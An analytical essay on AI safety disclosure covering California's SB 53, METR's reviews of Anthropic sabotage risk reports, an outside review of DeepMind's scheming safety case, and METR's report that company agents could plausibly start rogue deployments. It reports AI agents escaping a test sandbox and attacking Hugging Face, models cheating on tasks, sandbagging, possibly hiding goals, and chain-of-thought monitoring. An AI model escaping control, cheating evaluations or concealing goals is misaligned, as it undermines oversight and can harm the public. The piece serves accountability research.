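California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires specific disclosures and bans misleading statements. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, it covers frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

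The act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

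| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The developer's safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of the risk assessments and their results | The assessments themselves, or any assessment of models in internal use |
| Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The assessments themselves |
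| Legislature and governor | Yearly reports on incidents and employees' warnings, starting in 2027 | The names of the companies, unless officials forward the original reports |
| Officers and directors | Concerns that employees raise through an internal channel, at least once a quarter | Concerns that accuse the officer or director in question |
| Outside reviewers | Nothing by right, though the developer must say how far it involved them | Access to the model or the evidence |

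None of these outside readers has a right to see a full risk assessment. Even the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, gets only a summary. The Lewis group could check the summary of the Reactor Safety Study because it also had the main report and appendices. The agency's staff would have to ask the developer for more, and the act does not require the developer to provide it.

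The summaries and incident reports that the agency receives are exempt from California's public records law, so a researcher could not use a records request to compare a developer's confidential summary with its published one. Erick Turner's group made a similar comparison for antidepressants. It obtained some of the FDA's reviews under the federal Freedom of Information Act and found what the journals had left out.

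Legislators justified the exemption by saying that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep a weakness secret until it is repaired, but the exemption has no time limit, so reports can be withheld for years afterward with little justification. The agency and the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The act has no such provision for the summaries of internal risk.

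An earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to disclose more to the public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made summaries of them confidential. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given someone outside the company a reason to read the full assessments. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

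### Redactions and summaries

A developer may redact a published document only if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the original text for five years.

The European Medicines Agency also makes companies justify their redactions, but its staff can reject a redaction before publication. In California, developers don't need approval for their redactions, and the act does not name anyone who may inspect the unredacted text they keep. The attorney general could presumably demand that text in an investigation. Some developers promise more than the law requires, as Anthropic does in its redaction rules.

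The larger gap is that these rules apply only to redactions, while most of what the public receives is a summary. Suppose the developer of the invented filter reports that it stopped 97 of 100 attacks and blacks out how the other three worked. The developer has to explain the redaction and keep the text. If the developer instead writes a summary that never mentions the three attacks, the rules don't require it to explain the omission or keep the missing details. Drug companies got around the European rules in a similar way, by leaving out confidential details when they wrote their study reports.

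Andrea Martinez, in a post for the American University Business Law Review, warns of the opposite danger, that developers may have to disclose too much. She points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, so developers presumably cannot redact what they send to the state. Their internal assessments may contain data licensed from other companies under non-disclosure agreements, and submitting it could break those agreements. But the act requires only a summary of these assessments, which a developer can usually write without another company's data. Her concern applies more strongly to published documents, where a developer may have to redact enough to honor its contracts without redacting more than the law allows.

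### Misleading statements

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The act does not define "materially", so courts may borrow the test from securities law.

A statement does not break the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception late, and it protects honest mistakes, which are common in a young science. It might also protect a statement like the one Boeing's chief technical pilot made about MCAS in November 2016, if he did not know how far the engineers had extended the system. But even if he spoke in good faith, a court could find it unreasonable for a company to make safety claims without first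 asking its engineers.

The act also does little about true statements that later become false. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, but it has no general duty to correct an earlier claim. If it learns more about an incident it has already reported, it "may" amend that report but does not have to.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set the limit at $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. The smallest company that counts as large has annual revenue of $500 million, of which $1 million is 0.2 per cent. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from misleading the public, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

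### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after the act took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI was more careful in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, writing that it was treating the model as high risk but had no definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

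OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models in this category against misbehaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. If true, this would violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, thought the original wording was clear.

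If Calvin is right, OpenAI should have followed the framework as written or changed it before the release. A developer may change its framework but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The good-faith exception would not help OpenAI because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI has a much better defence. The act may therefore reward vague frameworks, since a company can more easily show that it kept a vague promise than a precise one.

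The two sides also disagreed about the evidence on autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, though such results do not prove that a model has the kind of autonomy the framework describes.

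The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project could not sue for the penalty itself, so if officials did not sue, the public might never learn whether they had found OpenAI's reading persuasive or had not looked into it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different matter. That July, during testing, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and neither directly seeks penalties under SB 53.

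California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. SB 53 bans such misleading statements when they concern catastrophic risk. But the older laws let Bonta argue that the testing itself was unlawful, and he can ask the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

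OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack fits that description. The legislature had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

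Bonta's office investigated by subpoena instead. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The office says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described selected incidents only in general terms. If this is accurate, the office knew roughly how many incidents had occurred but could not judge how serious most of them were. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the office as saying that such attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

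OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri says in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot about one attack and still withhold the details of the others. No court has ruled on the allegations.

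### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much of SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and the maximum penalty will be higher, at $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union gives its regulator much more to read. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce such risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

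A European regulator can compare a developer's public summary with the full report, but SB 53 does not give California's agency enough information to do the same. The European public may get less than Californians do, since a developer can sometimes decide that no summary is needed. Europeans therefore depend more on the AI Office to read the reports critically and speak up when a summary is misleading.

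### When the official reader stops publishing

The US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August members of Congress began asking why. The centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had an acting director since.

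Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's ties to the White House were also growing, and that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the centre will alter its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The former officials' account does not show that anyone has changed a finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

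The silence is a problem even if nobody has interfered, because readers cannot tell whether the centre found nothing serious or withheld what it found. A developer could truthfully write in its SB 53 report that the centre had tested its model, and the public would have no official account of the results to compare with the developer's. The Atomic Energy Commission left the public in a similar position when it withheld its 1965 update on reactor accidents.

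The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms as another check on their companies' safety practices. But the companies can limit what these firms see or stop using them.

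## Outside reviews of safety cases from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published three reviews of risk reports by Anthropic. Its staff read passages that Anthropic had removed from the public versions and could ask the company's researchers questions. Each time they agreed that the risk was low, but in the third review they found that Anthropic had not given enough evidence to show it. Another group reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, relying almost entirely on the published text.

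### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Under its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the full version, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic may remove material from the public version to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, or for other reasons. It promises to disclose every redaction and aims to explain each one briefly.

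Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or would contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A report is heavily redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, can decide whether a report is heavily redacted.

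This rule would not have required any of METR's three reviews. Anthropic (2026) had determined that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model they covered, was below even the threshold for automating entry-level research. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

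Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on working with companies like it. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, whereas in early 2026 Anthropic could still have blocked reviews by the nonprofit METR altogether. METR labels all three reviews "Partnership" rather than "No company involvement" in its list of *Featured Research*.

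In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomed Anthropic's risk reports but pointed out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Whether an outside reviewer can correct for that depends on what the reviewer asks and what the company is willing to answer.

### The pilot review, October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* was the company's first report of this kind, written as practice for possible future obligations. It assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. It judged that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable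 dangerous goals.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators received both the redacted and the unredacted text. Anthropic asked them to judge the redactions by four criteria, which it has since added to its policy. They found the redactions small, justified and marked where they occurred.

Only the redactions about how the new models differed from earlier ones were material to METR's assessment. These included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computation needed to reach a given performance if algorithms had stayed the same. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared such an estimate, without giving the figure. METR had the figure but could not directly verify it.

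The most useful finding came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic relied partly on reading this text for signs of bad intentions, which works less well if training has put pressure on what the model writes there. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted texts would not have exposed this mistake, because Anthropic's own staff had believed the pressure was negligible.

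METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, in case the company had misrepresented something. It completed one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, and readers cannot check the answers themselves because METR was not able to publish them.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the problems. METR gave these totals in a footnote, so readers knew that the report had improved but could not see everything that had been wrong with it.

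### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR began its review the next day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 12 March. The evaluators applied the same four criteria to five redacted passages.

| Criterion | Question | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
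| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons right? | Broadly yes, but one label was too narrow |
| Balance | Do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

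Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection", and METR accepted all four labels. One of those passages contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's current policy defines the category to include "other confidential business information", so the label fits that definition better than the ordinary meaning of the words. A reader who did not know the definition might have wrongly assumed that the passage described a secret training method.

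The fifth label was "public safety reasons", which METR would have changed to "public safety and operational security reasons". A reader of the original label would assume that the passage could help someone harm the public, when part of the reason was presumably to protect Anthropic's own operations. The choice of label would not have changed anyone's view of the risk, but only someone who had read the passages could establish that.

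### What Anthropic told METR privately

The four criteria cover only passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and much of what it disclosed had never been in the report. METR did not assess whether each piece of this information belonged in the report. Someone who read only the risk report would not know that this information had been left out, though METR described several of the omissions in its review.

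One omission from the report concerned Anthropic's scan of its simulated training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those and found them no more worrying than the rest. These two facts, which would have fit in one sentence of the report, substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

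Another concerned a test of whether Opus 4.6, when told to, could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that it did significantly better than earlier models, but then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Readers needed the correction for the same reason, even though the original error had made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was.

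Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR disagreed after learning in private how much the scale and training had changed. Before publication, METR reworded this objection to reveal less about the changes. According to METR, none of its major conclusions depended on the details it removed. The public can see that the two organisations disagreed but has no figures to judge which was right.

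Anthropic dismissed the results of one test because the model was clearly performing below its real ability, but did not give the score. When METR asked about the score, Anthropic privately confirmed that it was low. This exchange later led Anthropic to add information to its public report.

### Two drafts, two reviews

Anthropic revised the report after reading a draft of METR's review and sent METR the new version on 3 March. METR reviewed that version separately and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had argued as if dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could produce them too. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its usual training was unlikely to produce such goals.

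METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends its review of the February version, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Publishing both is better than the footnote in the pilot review because readers can see which weaknesses Anthropic corrected only after someone else pointed them out.

The revision did not resolve the main disagreement. In both reviews, METR was uncertain whether Anthropic could rule out that Opus 4.6 was hiding bad goals during testing. METR thought the model might recognise artificial tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

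METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence Anthropic could not have had when it released the model.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Accounts of the survey's result differed.

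| Where the result appears | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| Original answers | Eleven people thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible |
| System card | Five people first gave positive answers, and after follow-up Anthropic concluded that nobody thought the model met the threshold |
| Sabotage report | "0 of 16 participants" believed it |
| METR's March review | All five changed their answers after follow-up, so "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result |
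| METR's May review | One of the five never directly gave a negative answer |

In March, METR compared the sabotage report with the system card and noticed the five changed answers. It also worried that people might have felt pressured by the follow-ups to change their minds. For the May review, it obtained the questionnaire and a summary of the follow-ups, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's March review had therefore been wrong about this person. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) more accurately reports that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

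A more serious flaw in the questionnaire was that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49 per cent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

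METR thought the survey's wording could also lead employees to understate what the model could do. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and said at the top of the form that employees' answers would help to rule that level in or out. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's own experiments with software developers also made it doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

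Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for the follow-ups, writing that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR read summaries of the exchanges and saw no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups could lower the count of positive answers but not raise it. Employees can misread a question in either direction, and if some of the other eleven had been picturing a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, nobody would have found out.

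Anthropic had published the five original answers in the system card, but someone who read only "0 of 16" would have had no reason to look there.

### The May 2026 review

The survey was again the main evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section covers the risk that a model able to do research by itself could advance weapons or AI development faster than governments could respond. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model was very low. METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

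METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, because progress could still accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that a model would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, and so had inferred that a model weak at AI research was safe in those fields too. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it, ideally with a comparison of how models perform in each field.

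METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. A company deciding whether to release its next model will not have months of public use as evidence, so it needs a safety case that is convincing without them. The review took nine weeks from start to publication, and METR noted that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

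This time Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions, so the four criteria did not apply. But Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not published, including internal tests, the full survey and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR found the summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with what it had seen, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more. Anthropic's policy has the same gap as SB 53's redaction rules, because it does not require outside review of a report that summarises the evidence and redacts nothing.

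METR again published two reviews, but it wrote the updated one before Anthropic had changed the report. It expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and describe the software improvements as "modest", so it removed two issues. In the updated summary, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and explains in a footnote that it assumed these changes would be made. In the original summary, METR reports one significant issue, the miscounted answer, and it recommends that readers use the original.

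### DeepMind's safety case and Assurance 2.0

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. If both are necessary, a model that lacks either one cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the required abilities.

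*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby for safety-critical systems. Reviewers search each step of a safety case for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or might not follow. They aim to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the system. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini was not safe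 to deploy, because a developer writing its own safety case tends to look for evidence that its system is safe.

The method weighs a test result by comparing how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, the ratio is P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*), and multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a model fails a stealth test that a model without stealth would fail 95 per cent of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 5 per cent of the time, the failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks stealth by 19. But if a stealthy model would fail 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because the test leaves out tools it would have in real use, the failure multiplies those odds by only about 1.2.

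Barrett and colleagues thought the probabilities too subjective to publish numbers of this kind, so they described the strength of the evidence in words. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's survey was weak evidence, because employees who thought the model fairly close to replacing a researcher could have given the same answer as those who thought it nowhere near.

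The group also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported this premise partly by claiming that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues pointed to a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cited a 2012 software error that sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

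CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both events were accidents at other companies, so they are not evidence that DeepMind's oversight would miss deliberate sabotage. But they show that one change approved in the ordinary way can do enormous damage without anyone hiding anything, and DeepMind had supported its claim with little more than an analogy with human employees.

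Much of the rest of the review concerned information that Barrett and colleagues could not find. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They could not tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also the tools and safeguards around it. DeepMind had written that it applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers did not know whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They had no access to any hazard analysis DeepMind might have done, and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

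Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's document by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as exploratory research, many of the gaps they found are less serious. A single conversation might have resolved others, as happened with some of METR's objections. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for a clear argument and for releasing its tests, and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field. They relied mainly on published material, so readers can check most of their criticisms, unlike those METR bases on a private message from Anthropic.

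With closer contact, Barrett and colleagues would have considered rejecting the safety case early and asking for the missing analyses before spending more time on it. They accept that developers must keep some evidence confidential, but recommend that developers disclose that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Anthropic showed METR a good deal of unpublished evidence, but Anthropic's readers had to learn from METR that the scan of training tasks had been incomplete.

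## METR's report on four AI companies, May 2026

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR examined the company's arguments about its own models. On 19 May 2026, METR published its own assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, titled *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR confidential information for the report, and any of them could have dropped out partway through without the public knowing.

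### Four private reports and one public one

Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. It also told METR what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR assessed the companies over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of waiting for one of them to release a model. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so an assessment tied to release can come too late.

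METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report using those facts, its own tests and published sources such as system cards. The companies had no right under the agreements to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

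METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have kept the deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

### The redaction summary statement

The report opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR assures readers that, apart from cases noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

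Readers need this assurance because some of the removals are unmarked. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing part highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note. Anthropic had marked each redaction in its Opus 4.6 report, but readers of the four-company report have to rely on METR's judgement that the unmarked removals were not highly relevant.

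METR had seen the unredacted material, so it was well placed to judge the removals. But it judged only whether a removal affected its own conclusions, and other readers have different decisions to make. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short account for its supporters, mentions that the companies' systems for monitoring agents varied in quality. A regulator choosing which company to inspect first would want to know whose system was worst.

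METR deliberately avoided inviting such comparisons. It mentioned this decision while explaining how its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the report. If the four monitoring systems had scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 out of 1, a reader who learned only the average, 0.6, would think the weakest system three times as good as it was.

### What METR held back

In a footnote, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It said it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and had left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

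Any careful author would cut a claim that is both weak and irrelevant. Cutting such claims could still bias the report if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, much as Anthropic's one-sided follow-ups could bias its staff survey.

METR's main finding was that the companies' own agents might set up a hidden operation. No company would welcome that finding, so its publication suggests that METR was willing to report bad news. But the finding covered all four companies, so it did not embarrass any one of them in particular.

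The pressure on METR comes from its need for access to unreleased models, which donors cannot provide, and not from money. A commenter on METR's online summary of the report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to the August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*.

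In its progress report to supporters, METR called this the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, and said it had been able to state its finding without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It linked to the full report but did not mention the companies' right to leave, the redactions or the claims it had held back. These omissions would hardly change anyone's view of the AI agents, but they might matter to a donor who wanted METR to hold companies to account.

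### Why silence can hide bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens when a seller can prove how good a product is but doesn't have to. The same reasoning applies to safety evidence. Suppose each company has a safety score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and everyone knows that each company has a report proving its score. A company can publish or withhold its report but can't fake it. Each company wants readers to think its score is as high as possible.

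If no company published, readers would assume that each had the average score, 1/2, so every company above 1/2 would gain by publishing. Once those companies had published, readers would assume that the others averaged 1/4, so every company above 1/4 would publish too. This would continue until every company except the worst had a reason to publish, and readers would correctly assume that any company that didn't publish had the lowest possible score.

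Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if some companies might have nothing to publish. Let *q* be the chance that a company has no report. Readers cannot tell such a company from one that is hiding a bad score. Let *t* be the score that readers assume for any silent company. A company with a report will publish it only if its score is above *t*, so *t* is also the cut-off for publishing.

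To find *t*, readers average over everyone who is silent. Companies without a report make up a share *q* of all companies, and their average score is 1/2. Companies hiding a score below *t* make up a share (1 − *q*)*t*, and their average is *t*/2. If readers are right on average, then

*t* = [*q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*)*t* × *t*/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is

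*t* = (√*q* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If *q* is 1/4, the cut-off is 1/3. Out of 12 typical companies, three have no report, three have one and hide it, and six publish. Readers assume a score of 1/3 for each of the six companies that don't publish. The three hiding a report average 1/6, so readers think they are twice as safe as they are. The three without a report average 1/2, so readers underrate them.

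Even a small chance that a company has an innocent reason for not publishing a report makes it much easier for others to hide theirs. If only one company in 100 has no report, the cut-off is 1/11, so about 9 per cent of the companies with a report can benefit from hiding it.

### Silent withdrawal

A company in METR's pilot could withhold METR's private report on it. The company could leave at any time before it approved the release of its information, apparently even after reading METR's assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers cannot tell whether some other developer never took part or read its assessment and left. There is no sign that any company left, but the terms would have kept a departure secret.

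Most AI developers did not take part, so *q* is high here, and the cut-off rises towards 1/2 as *q* approaches 1. A company that did worse than average could therefore have left with little damage to its reputation. The industry assessment would then have omitted one of the weaker companies, and readers would probably not have learned this from the redaction statement, which covers only the participating companies.

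The real case is more complicated than the model. METR did not reduce its findings to a single score, and a company might leave to protect a trade secret or because its staff were too busy. But a company that leaves because of bad results can also claim one of these innocent reasons.

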